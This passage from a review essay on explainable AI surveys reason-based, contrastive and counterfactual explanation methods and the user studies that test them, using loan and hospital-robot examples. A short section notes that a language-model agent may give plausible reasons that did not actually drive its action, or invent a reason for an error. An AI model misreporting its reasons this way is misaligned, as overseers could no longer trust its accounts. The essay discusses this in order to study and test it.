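These results may not apply to simpler systems. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a program that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement of what caused the result. The bank's formula is more like this program than like a car in traffic, so the loan applicant may also prefer to hear what would have changed the decision, even if she jokes about what the computer "thought".

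People can also credit a machine with mental abilities it doesn't have. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tries to trick a robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looks away. Nineteen percent of the viewers explained the robot's behaviour by its belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly act on information about objects around them and can't reason about people's minds in this way. The viewers who made this mistake were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation, so misunderstanding a robot's mind may affect how people treat it.

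### Reason explanations from BDI agents

A BDI agent stores its beliefs and goals explicitly, so software can turn them into reasons. Harbers and colleagues used fixed patterns to generate explanations from such agents. Winikoff and colleagues later developed a more general algorithm, based on research that found people explain their choices by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings". The algorithm represents valuings as preferences for one option over another.

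Suppose the hospital robot is a BDI agent with three ways to deliver the medicine. It can use the main corridor if it is open, use the basement if the doors are unlocked, or hand the medicine to a porter if one is free. Today the main corridor is closed, the basement is unlocked and a porter is free. If the robot goes through the basement, the algorithm gives these reasons:

- **Desire:** It wanted to deliver the medicine through the basement. The algorithm leaves out the broader goal of delivering the medicine because it is less informative.
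- **Beliefs:** The basement was unlocked and the main corridor was closed. The first belief made this option possible, and the second ruled out an alternative.
- **Valuing:** It preferred the basement to the porter. The algorithm infers this because both options were available and the robot chose the basement.

Each reason comes from the agent's own plans, beliefs and choices, so an engineer can check it. A planning program can give similar explanations, because its facts and goal are explicit too.

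The nurse might still ask why the robot prefers the basement to a porter. Winikoff notes that programmers can make such preferences easier to explain by recording how each option affects the agent's values. In his example, an agent can fetch free but poor coffee from the kitchen or good but expensive coffee from the shop. If it chose the kitchen, it could then say that it wanted to save money. But this wouldn't explain who decided that saving money mattered more than good coffee, which is part of the causal history of the agent's reasons. The algorithm doesn't provide that history.

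Using familiar concepts doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help. Winikoff found no clear benefit to users from explanations that cite beliefs and desires, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. He didn't test explanations without beliefs and desires, so we can't tell from his experiment whether people would have preferred those.

### What an explanation leaves people to guess

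Folk psychology can also help find weaknesses in explanation methods that don't mention beliefs or goals. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people fill the gaps in an explanation with guesses based on how humans think. They consider an explanation successful if the system's later behavior doesn't contradict the understanding the explanation gave someone.

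In one of their examples, a self-driving car misreads a speed limit of 20 km/h as 50 because debris covers its camera. It drives at 50, hits a bump it couldn't detect, and crashes into a wall. Jacovi and colleagues divide a complete explanation into four parts:

- **Internal representation:** how the system interpreted the situation. The car's software registered a limit of 50.
- **Representation causes:** what led to this interpretation. These were the sign, the camera and the debris.
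- **External causes:** what affected the outcome without affecting the interpretation. This was the bump.
- **Contrast case:** what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

The first three parts resemble Malle's reasons, causal histories and enabling factors. Jacovi and colleagues found that every common type of explanation method they examined leaves out at least one of the four parts. The table shows some of the false conclusions people might draw.

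| Method | Example | What people have to guess | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Mexican" mattered most in classifying a restaurant review as positive | How the model interpreted the word | They think the nationality mattered, but it was the type of food |
| Concept attribution (finding human concepts inside a model) | The model detected "whiskers" in a photograph of a cat | What in the photograph caused this | They think it was the cat's whiskers, but it was long grass |
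| Influential training example | A photograph of a tiger led the model to classify a cat as a carnivore | What the model found similar | They think it was the stripes, but it was something else |

The bank's list of attributions has the same weakness. It shows the applicant that her two years of employment counted against her, but not how the bank's model uses them. The formula adds 0.4 to the score for two years of employment, whether an applicant spent them with one employer or in four different jobs. Without knowing this, she might assume that the bank sees her as someone who can't keep a job, and expect it to prefer the applicant with one employer. The bank could prevent this mistake by saying that only the total number of years counts.

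Jacovi and colleagues identified these mistakes by analysing the methods and did not test how often people make them. By their standard for success, a wrong explanation could also count as successful, because an applicant who deals with the bank only once may never see anything that contradicts her false idea of how it decides. Jacovi and colleagues say that accuracy is useful for success but not necessary, and they recommend letting people test their ideas by questioning the system. The applicant could then ask about a person with four jobs and discover her mistake.

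### Does it matter whether a machine really has beliefs?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Thellman and colleagues summarise them:

- **Physical stance:** predict from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. A computer has far too many parts for this.
- **Design stance:** predict by following its program. The best chess programs are too complex for this, even for their designers.
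- **Intentional stance:** treat the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules, and work out its best move.

Dennett considers it legitimate to say that the computer "wants" to win if this helps to predict its moves. Datteri (2025) explains that, on this view, two people who attribute the same beliefs to a robot will make the same predictions, even if only one of them thinks the beliefs are real. Thellman and colleagues compare this to watching a Donald Duck cartoon. Viewers understand that Donald is angry with the chipmunks stealing his pancakes, but don't think that he exists.

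Critics object that a classifier has no beliefs or desires, and that talking as if it did encourages people to expect human abilities from it. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which not only people without a background in AI but also computer science students attributed human-like thinking to AI systems based on the systems' explanations.

Dennett's own standard supports the critics in the case of the bank's model. Someone who treated the model as a lender that wants its money back would expect it to approve the applicant if her wealthy parents guaranteed the loan. But the formula has no input for a guarantee, so her score would stay at −0.4 and the bank would still refuse. Anyone who knows the formula can predict the model's decisions perfectly without mentioning beliefs.

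By contrast, someone who knows that the hospital robot is trying to reach the ward can predict, without knowing its program, that it will look for another route when the basement is closed too. Gyevnar and colleagues make the same point about a driver who intends to get home. The driver will still get there if the usual road is closed, so knowing the intention helps us predict more than knowing the route does. Explaining a system by its goals therefore works well when the system can reach the same goal in different ways.

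Explaining a machine by its beliefs and goals can obscure who is responsible for what it does, even when the explanation helps people predict its behavior. "The robot preferred the basement to a porter" sounds as if the robot had decided what mattered, when its developers did. Thellman and de Graaf cite research in which people wrongly blamed robots for errors. In the loan example, "the computer thought you were a bad risk" draws attention away from the people who chose the model and the threshold. Malle's theory suggests correcting this by giving the causal history as well as the reason. The bank could say that its staff set the threshold and that the model's weights came from past loans.

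Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways to deal with people's tendency to see machines as human. Designers can adapt the system to what people expect, tell people what it can and can't do, or make clear that it has no mind. Making clear that it has no mind would suit the bank's formula. Hospital staff could still find it convenient to talk about the robot's goals, but they would be told about its limits, for example that it can't detect when someone is lying to it.

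### Language models that give their own reasons

Agents built on language models can state reasons fluently without a separate explanation algorithm, so the form of an explanation is less informative about why the agent acted. When a BDI agent reports a belief, the report comes from an entry in its program. A language model has learned from human writing, which is full of reasons, and can produce a convincing reason whether or not that reason influenced the action.

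Jacovi and colleagues examined earlier models trained to explain their outputs in words. They found the same gaps as in concept attribution, since "because it has whiskers" doesn't reveal what in the photograph led to that statement. They cite a study in which students and non-experts attributed more human-like thinking to an AI system when its explanation was in natural language. The experiments with Ellis and the blue car may therefore underestimate how much people attribute such thinking to language models, because neither the robot nor the car explained itself.

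Suppose a language model controls the hospital robot and writes, "I went through the basement because the main corridor was closed." An engineer can check the robot's records for a notice that the corridor was closed. But even if there was one, it may not have influenced the choice. To test that, the engineer could repeat the situation without the notice. If the robot still goes through the basement, the closure probably didn't make the difference. This test treats a stated reason as Dennett would, by checking whether it predicts behaviour. It doesn't settle whether language models generally give their real reasons.

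Accidents are a further problem. A BDI agent's plan shows whether it intended to go to the basement, so software can identify a wrong turn as an accident. If a nurse asks a language model "Why did you go to the basement?", the question implies that there was a reason, and the model may generate a false one for a navigation error. Designers could reduce this risk by having the software first compare the action with the recorded plan and report a fault if they don't match.

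## What did explanation methods take over from the social sciences?

Unlike a self-driving car, the bank's formula has nothing like a goal that an explanation could cite. For models of this kind, one much-studied alternative to a list of attributions is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. The bank might tell the applicant, "If you earned 40,000 euros, we would have granted the loan." This resembles what Miller recommended, since it contrasts the refusal with an approval and mentions one fact instead of three, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the method came from research on human explanation.

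### The legal and philosophical origins of counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the approach its best-known form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They started from the European data protection regulation, which they read as giving people a general overview of automated processing but no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. They also noted that companies want to keep their models secret and that laypeople could do little with millions of internal variables. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it tells people what would change a decision without describing the model. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

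The idea of counterfactual explanation came from philosophy. Some theories of knowledge require that a person would not believe a claim if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this condition to explanation, so that a fact q explains why someone believes p if they would not believe p without q. They took the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that produces a different outcome, from David Lewis. They also cited Lipton's work on contrastive explanation as a guide to which counterfactuals are relevant.

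Wachter and colleagues cite Miller's review in a footnote, in a list of works by law and ethics scholars. The psychology in their argument comes from a 1956 article on working memory by a different Miller, George Miller. They argued that if people can hold about seven items in mind, nobody may ever be able to take in a network with ten million parameters.

Computer scientists had also worked on similar ideas earlier. Miller notes that users of MYCIN could ask "Why didn't you do X?", and Wachter and colleagues credit David Martens and Foster Provost with a method that finds the words to remove from a web page so that a classifier no longer labels it "adult". Miller's review may have mattered more for spreading the idea than for introducing it. Keane, Kenny and colleagues surveyed 100 counterfactual methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) and wrote that the review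 "perhaps convinced the XAI community" of the importance of such explanations.

### Finding the nearest approved application

The method of Wachter and colleagues searches for an altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the desired output, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real input and the altered one. λ sets the weight given to reaching the desired output. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

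Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. This deviation is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, so a change counts for less if the feature varies a lot. In the loan example, the usual spread can be used instead. The applicant needs another 0.4 points to reach the threshold of 0.

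| Change | Points gained | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 10,000 euros more | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Work two more years | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Owe 8,000 euros less | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 |

Raising income adds the least distance for any number of points gained, so mixing in other changes would only increase the distance. The method's answer is therefore an income of 40,000 euros, which it approaches from below as λ grows. With λ = 10, the best income is about 38,400 euros and the score is −0.06. With λ = 100, the best income is about 39,800 euros and the score is −0.006. The bank would have to round up, or the applicant could follow the advice and still miss the threshold.

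The result depends heavily on how the software measures distance. If it squared the changes and added them up, the suggestion would be that she earn about 3,600 euros more, owe 4,400 euros less and work about two months longer. Wachter and colleagues preferred their own measure partly because it tends to produce suggestions that change only a few features.

Wachter and colleagues compared such measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam score. With unscaled squared distances, some suggestions were absurd, such as a grade-point average of 8.4, or a race of 0.3 when the only possible values were 0 and 1. With their preferred measure and race limited to those two values, the suggestions changed only the exam score for three white students but both the exam score and race for two Black students, which revealed that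 the network's predictions depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, just as an answer about income doesn't prove that the applicant's debt was irrelevant.

### Pertinent negatives, foil trees and diverse sets

Later methods changed what an explanation contains. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed that explanations include what is absent from an input. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. They call such absences pertinent negatives. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough on its own to produce the same classification.

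Their method for finding pertinent negatives also looks for a small change to the input that produces a different output, but the change may only add things. For images, they use a second network to keep the altered picture realistic. For a handwritten 3, for example, a pertinent negative is a short line at the top that would have made the classifier read it as a 5. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that, despite the new name, finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to the familiar calculation of finding a counterfactual explanation.

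Pertinent positives, by contrast, depend on what "absent" means. If the bank represents absent information with zeros, an empty application scores −1.0, so nothing in the applicant's file is needed for a refusal. If it uses typical values, all three of her shortfalls are needed.

van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, used a contrast to shorten lists of features. Their method generates or samples cases, gives those close to the case in question more weight, and asks the model to classify them. It then trains a decision tree, a series of simple tests, to separate the foil from everything else. Each end point of the tree is a leaf. The software finds the leaf that contains the case and the nearest leaf for the foil, then reports only the tests on the way to the foil's leaf that the two don't share. For the loan, this might leave the single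 test "income of at least 40,000 euros".

On three standard data sets with four to 13 features, the explanations averaged 1.33 tests. The trees agreed well with the models, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on average. But short explanations can still be wrong. In the published example, an iris would need narrower petals to count as versicolor instead of setosa, which appears to be backwards because setosa has the narrower petals in that data set.

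In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), Mothilal, Sharma and Tan developed DiCE, which offers several counterfactuals at once. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended this, since a single counterfactual may depend on something a person can't change. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives DiCE's objective as the sum of two averages, the distance from the desired output and the distance from the real input, minus a measure of how much the counterfactuals differ from one another. Without that measure, all the suggestions to the loan applicant would be the same 10,000 euros of income. If it had enough weight, she could also learn that less debt or more years in work would be enough.

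### Contrastive plans and causal chains

The user usually names the foil when the system is an agent that plans its actions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), which cites both Lipton and Miller, turns the user's question into a restriction on the planning problem. Suppose a nurse asks why the hospital robot carried the medicine through the basement rather than giving it to a porter. The planner adds the condition that a porter must carry the medicine, makes a new plan, and compares it with the original. The nurse might learn that her alternative would have taken ten minutes longer.

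In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues built explanations for agents that learn by trial and error, starting from the theory that people explain the world with causal models. To explain the choices of an agent that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, their method needs a graph of which variables in the game influence which others, with an action attached to each arrow. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) specifies that each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it. The software estimates these equations while the agent trains.

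If a player asks "Why A and not B?", the software calculates how each action would change the variables in the graph. It then puts the differences into a sentence template, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. An answer might be that building barracks leads to more soldiers, who can destroy more enemy buildings, while building a supply depot does not. The main weakness is that someone must supply the graph in advance. The agent also learned without any such model of the game, so the graph describes how its actions affect the game, not how it chose them.

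### Contrast, often with the wrong foil

Of the findings in Miller's review, contrast is the one that these methods most clearly share. They differ in who chooses the foil.

| Method | Foil | What keeps the answer short |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | The desired output | The smallest scaled change |
| Dhurandhar and colleagues | The nearest other class | The smallest addition |
| van der Waa and colleagues | The second most likely class | The nearest leaf of a tree |
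| DiCE | The desired output | Small changes that differ from one another |
| Contrastive plans | The user's alternative | Differences between two plans |
| Madumal and colleagues | The user's alternative | Differences between two causal chains |

For the bank, "the desired output" and "the nearest other class" both mean approval, so the choice of method hardly matters, but it does matter when there are three classes. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their method on invoices that a company had rated as low, medium or high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the nearest other class was high risk, so the explanation showed what would have raised the risk. A supplier who wondered why the rating wasn't low would not have found out from this explanation.

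van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own choice of foil, and left the problem to later work. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise calls the choice of foil "non-trivial" and notes that researchers on language processing seldom discuss contrastive explanations.

Miller considers most of these methods counterfactual but not truly contrastive, because they don't state the difference between fact and foil. "If you earned 40,000 euros, we would have granted the loan" leaves the applicant to compare this figure with her own income. He concedes that the distinction may be trivial for an algorithm, but thinks it matters for people's understanding. He also knew of no method for questions about two real cases, such as why the bank refused the applicant now but approved her last year. He cites a study in which intensive care doctors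 wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

### Few features instead of unusual ones

Like people, the methods also select among causes, but they mostly look for a small change rather than something abnormal. The two criteria can lead to different answers even when they use the same measure of spread. The applicant's debt is her most unusual value, but debt usually varies so little that changing it also counts as the largest change.

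With the bank's formula, the method of Wachter and colleagues would select income for every refused applicant. It selects the feature that needs the smallest change relative to its spread, which is always the one whose weight multiplied by its spread is largest. This product is 0.8 for income, 0.6 for years employed and 0.25 for debt, whoever applies. Suppose a man has a typical income and a typical employment record but owes 60,000 euros. Anyone who looked at his file would mention the debt, but the explanation he got from the method would be that he needed an income of 75,000 euros.

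US credit law uses another rule. Lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, usually no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that the official commentary suggests for choosing these reasons. One is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. In the loan example, this ranks the factors in the same order as the bank's attributions.

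| Rule | What it measures | Main reason for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reason, or attribution | Points lost compared with a typical applicant | Years employed |
| Abnormality | Distance from typical, in usual spreads | Debt |
| Nearest counterfactual | Change needed for approval, in usual spreads | Income |

All three answers are correct for the same formula, but they serve different purposes. Barocas and colleagues connect principal reasons with the right to know what counted against you, and counterfactuals with advice on what to do next. Focusing on easy changes could hide the fact that a decision depended mostly on something a person can't change, such as race.

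Counterfactual methods do focus on causes that someone can control, as people do, but the spread of a feature is a poor measure of control. It shows how much applicants differ from one another, not how hard the feature would be for this applicant to change. Barocas and colleagues call such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" and point out that two lenders with different data could give different explanations. If the usual spread of income were 10,000 euros instead of 20,000, the extra income would count as a change of 1 instead of 0.5. The method would then name years employed, though the formula would be the same.

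### Causes in the model and causes in the world

"If you earned 40,000 euros, the bank would have granted the loan" is a causal claim about the bank's model, and arithmetic confirms it. The applicant may also take it to mean two things about the world: that a higher income would make her better able to repay, which the formula can't establish, and that she will get the loan if she now raises her income.

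Wachter and colleagues said clearly that a counterfactual doesn't support the first of these claims. Their example is someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn, although star signs don't make anyone trustworthy.

The second claim fails if, for example, the applicant borrows 10,000 euros for a course that raises her income to 40,000. Her higher income adds 0.4 points, but her new debt subtracts 0.5. Her score falls from −0.4 to −0.5 and the bank refuses her again. The explanation depended on her debt staying the same but did not include debt, so she had no reason to avoid borrowing.

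The target in the advice can also be higher than necessary. If she waits a year for a pay rise, her extra year in work adds 0.2 points, so an income of 35,000 euros is enough. In a similar example from Barocas and colleagues, changing jobs raises a person's income but resets the length of employment that the lender counts.

Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out causal models of the world, arguing that such models are hard to build and explain and that counterfactuals are useful without them. Their argument is convincing when someone wants to check a decision. If the bank has recorded an income of 30,000 euros and the applicant really earns 40,000, she can tell from the counterfactual that she was refused the loan because of the mistake, without knowing what causes income. The argument is much less convincing when the bank presents the same counterfactual as advice.

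### Hidden assumptions and the cost of removing them

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind such explanations. Two are that a change in a feature corresponds to an action and that the data alone can put features on a common scale, and both failed in the loan example. A third is that the decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life, but an applicant who stays in a job to build up years of employment may give up better health insurance elsewhere.

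The last assumption is that the model is stable, rewards steady movement in the recommended direction, and has only two outcomes. Real lenders retrain their models, so the threshold may move while the applicant follows the advice. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five. Lenders set interest rates as well as deciding whether to lend, so advice on getting an expensive loan may be useless to someone who would only accept a cheap one.

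Barocas and colleagues discuss several remedies. Wachter and colleagues had argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender must grant the loan if the applicant makes the change, even if the lender has since replaced the model. Diverse sets of counterfactuals and interactive tools let people choose changes that suit their lives. But the more a lender reveals, the easier it becomes to reconstruct the model. Anyone who knows that the bank's formula is linear could work out the whole boundary between refusal and approval from its three single changes. This undermines one of the main attractions of counterfactuals for companies, that they could explain decisions and keep their models secret.

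### Keane's five deficits

The survey by Keane and colleagues criticised how researchers evaluate counterfactual methods. They listed five deficits:

- **Users:** Few researchers test their methods on people. Only seven of the 100 methods had a user study that compared them with another method.
- **Plausibility:** Researchers define a plausible explanation in whatever way suits their method. A very close counterfactual can still be senseless, such as a house with 2.312 rooms.
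- **Sparsity:** Researchers agree that an explanation should change few features, but disagree on how many. Some propose one or two, others eight to 30.
- **Coverage:** Only 22% report how often their method produces good explanations across a set of cases.
- **Comparison:** Only 40% compare their method with any other, and some of these only compare versions of their own.

Keane and colleagues write in their abstract that 21% of the methods had been tested on users, but in the text they count 25 of 100. The lower figure seems to be 25 divided by all 117 papers in the survey. Both figures are close to the share Nauta and colleagues found for XAI methods in general.

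The deficit in sparsity is the most directly relevant to what researchers took from psychology. Keane and colleagues found that researchers based their preference for few features on intuition, sometimes with a vague reference to the limits of memory. Only one group, at the University of Ulm, had tested this preference directly, and its participants rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one.

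Keane and colleagues proposed standard tests of distance, sparsity and coverage, to be checked against studies with people. They admitted they had no test for whether a change is possible or makes causal sense, because researchers don't agree on how to measure this. An extra 10,000 euros of income would therefore score well on distance and sparsity even if the applicant had no way to earn it.

### Is Miller a guide or a decoration?

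A citation of Miller reflects real influence if the method would have been different without his findings. By this standard, the record is mixed. Madumal and colleagues built their method around causal models because of a theory of how people explain things. Van der Waa and colleagues cited Miller and his colleagues for the idea of a contrast and designed their tree around it, but they fixed the foil in advance and put off testing the explanations on people.

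Other methods are contrastive but don't draw on the social sciences. Dhurandhar and colleagues cite neither Miller's review nor the philosophers it draws on. They claim that people find explanations with pertinent negatives natural, and they support their remark about medicine and criminology with an article from *Medical Daily*, a health news site. Still, their method may fit the finding about contrast better than many methods that cite it.

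The finding that explanations are social had the least effect. The dialogue about the iris used fixed text templates, and Madumal and colleagues left adapting the answer to what the explainee knows for future work. In the article where he defined contrastive explanation, Miller complained that much of the research was still "built on the intuitions of authors". He noted that researchers even lacked common terms, with some writing about foils and others about pertinent negatives or "fault lines". He had made largely the same complaint in 2017, but now he was directing it at researchers who had accepted that explanations should be contrastive.

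### What newer methods do differently

Some recent methods, such as those of Buçinca and colleagues and Winikoff, pay more attention to the foil. Progress has been slower for the usual kind of counterfactual. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types, which differ, for instance, in whether they explain a single decision or the whole model, and in whether they give necessary or sufficient reasons for an outcome. It finds that nearly all existing methods are of one type, which gives sufficient reasons for single decisions. For example, an income of 40,000 euros is sufficient for the applicant's approval but not necessary, since having less debt would also lead to approval.

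Other recent work is about how hard it is to act on an explanation. Isacco Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, separates contrastive explanations from recommendations that take the consequences of an action into account. He argues that no single measure of difficulty fits everyone, and presents a tool that lets people change the features themselves, using their own knowledge of what is realistic. The loan applicant could immediately rule out earning more and try paying off debt instead.

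Beretta also counts how long a change takes. In the distance used above, two more years of work add 0.67, only slightly more than an extra 10,000 euros of income does, although they would delay the loan by two years. His method uses a causal graph to estimate how long changes take to have an effect. He warns that recommendations that ignore time may increase inequality for disadvantaged groups. But he tested the method on partly artificial data, and a bank using it would need the kind of causal knowledge that Wachter and colleagues had tried to do without.

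## Do explanations designed on these principles help their users?

An explanation that names a foil and leaves out most of the causes could help a user predict the system's next decision, make better decisions herself, or find out how to get a different result. She might also like the explanation more. Researchers have measured all of these, and an explanation that improves one often makes no difference to another.

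### "Why" and "why not"

In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different explanations, then tested how well they understood the system. People who had read why the system did something understood it better than people who had read why it didn't do something else. This poses a problem for the view that explanations should be contrastive, because "why not" explanations are the ones that address a foil. They may have helped less because each covers only what was missing in a single case. A loan applicant who is told that an income of 40,000 euros would have been enough for her learns little about how the bank treats other applicants.

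In a later study, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) tested contrastive explanations on advice for people with type 1 diabetes, who have to adjust their insulin before meals. They invented a system that uses facts such as planned exercise and hours of sleep to advise a higher or lower dose than usual. None of the participants had diabetes. One group read rules that gave the threshold between the two kinds of advice, such as more than 17 minutes of exercise. Another group saw example situations, and a third saw no explanation.

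In the first experiment, 45 people saw the advice for 18 situations. They then had to predict the advice for 30 new ones and name the factor that decided it. People who had read rules were significantly better at naming the factor. The type of explanation accounted for 41% of the variation in these scores, a large effect. But neither rules nor examples made people significantly better at predicting the advice (p = 0.26). The paper gives the same effect size for this comparison as for naming the factor, probably by mistake.

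People who had read rules also rated their own understanding of the system higher than people without explanations rated theirs. These ratings were a poor guide to actual understanding. Across all participants, self-rated understanding had a correlation of −0.007 with correct predictions and 0.19 with naming the right factor, and the latter was not significant.

The second experiment, with 45 new participants, used a system that was wrong in a third of cases. Participants got feedback on 18 decisions, then made 30 more without it. Both kinds of explanation led people to follow the advice significantly more often, but not to make significantly more correct decisions. The type of explanation accounted for 36% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, but only 8% of the variation in how often they were right.

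With about 15 people in each group, these experiments could reliably detect only large effects and may have missed a small benefit. They also can't isolate the effect of the contrast, because no group received an explanation without one. Other conditions favored the explanations. The researchers wrote them by hand, so the relevant factor was always correct, and there was only one possible foil.

Participants said afterwards that they found the explanations hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know the reason behind a rule. Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that explanations need more causal information. In the loan example, a threshold of 40,000 euros for one applicant likewise doesn't show that someone with more debt needs a higher income.

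### "If" and "because"

A counterfactual explanation and a causal one can contain the same fact. A bank could say, "If you earned 40,000 euros, we would have granted the loan," or "We refused the loan because you earn less than 40,000 euros." Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared the two kinds of explanation. They expected counterfactuals to convey more, because people who read one think of both the imagined case and the real one from the start, whereas people who read a causal explanation at first think only of the real case. But holding two possibilities in mind takes more effort.

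In their first experiment, 177 people saw 16 decisions by an app. For some participants, the app judged whether a person was over the alcohol limit for driving, and for others, whether a chemical was safe to handle. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but counterfactuals didn't lead to more accurate predictions.

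Greta Warren, Ruth Byrne and Mark Keane had found the same pattern in an earlier study. According to Celar and Byrne, people in that study trusted a system more and were more satisfied with it when it gave counterfactuals, but both kinds of explanation helped them equally to predict its decisions.

Counterfactuals did better in Celar and Byrne's second experiment. Participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. The reason isn't obvious, because the app was always right in both experiments, so a person who understood the subject and a person who understood the app should have given the same answers. The result should be replicated before designers rely on it.

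The subject mattered too. When the app was right, participants found explanations more helpful and gave more accurate answers about alcohol, which they knew something about, than about chemicals. The pattern reversed in two further experiments where the app was wrong. Someone who knows about alcohol will expect a sensible decision and so mispredict a faulty app. Celar and Byrne suggest that people may have few prior beliefs about finance. If so, the loan applicant is more like the participants who were asked about chemicals, and an explanation may help her less than the alcohol results suggest.

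None of these comparisons shows that either wording is better than no explanation. Celar and Byrne compared the two wordings without including a group that received neither. They also cite the insulin study as evidence that counterfactuals can help people predict a system, although that study's explanations made no significant difference to prediction.

When researchers ask only about preference, the answer depends on the person and the situation. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of automated homes and similar environments, participants had no strong overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. Those who liked short, practical explanations preferred counterfactuals, and those who liked longer ones with reasons preferred causal explanations. Causal explanations did better when time was short or the event was simple. Participants clearly preferred the wording of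 causal explanations but rated the content of counterfactuals slightly higher.

### Nearest changes and the changes people make

The nearest counterfactual changes the input least, but some methods accept a larger change so that the result resembles real data, on the theory that people will find it more plausible. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer tested this in 2022 with a game about feeding imaginary animals, in which players received counterfactuals after their choices. Players learned more from the nearest counterfactuals than from the ones that resembled real data. In a survey afterwards, the two groups did not differ in how they rated the experience.

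People don't necessarily choose the nearest change. In 2023, Delaney and colleagues asked people to correct images that a program had misclassified, and compared their edits with those of several automated methods. The methods made minimal edits, while people made larger ones that brought the image closer to a typical member of the right class. In the loan example, a method would add 10,000 euros of income, while a person might describe an applicant who is creditworthy in every respect.

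Together, these two studies suggest that people do not always learn most from the kinds of explanations they give. The comparison is loose, however, because one study used numbers in a game and the other used pictures.

### Ship's officers and the wrong foil

In the insulin study, the only alternative to a higher dose was a lower one, whereas navigation at sea offers many alternatives. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tried contrastive explanations with four experienced ship's officers. The officers watched videos of a simulated self-steering boat and accepted or rejected each manoeuvre it proposed for avoiding other vessels. The software compared its proposal with the original route and with one other manoeuvre, such as a turn to port. For each comparison, it named the objective on which the proposal improved most, such as the distance to another ship.

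On scales from 0 to 10, the officers rated the explanations as useful for supervising the boat and understanding its reasoning. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject a proposal, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the route on the map made the reason clear.

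Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are "an effective and satisfactory method" for supporting supervision, but their study can't show that the explanations were effective, because nobody did the task without them and the researchers didn't score the officers' decisions as right or wrong. The researchers also told the officers about contrastive explanations beforehand, and acknowledge that the novelty of the display may have raised the ratings.

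The officers' objections to the foils, the alternatives with which the software compared its proposal, are more informative. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the foil themselves. One said the comparison with slowing down was unnecessary, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three officers rejected the proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and make a manoeuvre that breaks a collision rule. The software could not address this, because it chose its reasons from seven costs, none of which covered an agreement with another ship.

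### Selected causes and causal chains

In 2023, Lai and colleagues tested AI explanations that were selective, as people's are. The explanations included only the model's reasons that people considered relevant to the decision. Participants judged relevance themselves in one experiment, and a panel of similar people did so in another. Selective explanations showed promise in reducing over-reliance on the AI and improving decisions. But some of the benefit came from participants giving their own input, so a bank that only shortened its list of attributions would not reproduce that part.

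Shortening an explanation can also have drawbacks. Van der Waa and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which people relied too much on the system when a rule had too many factors, and too much on themselves when it had too few.

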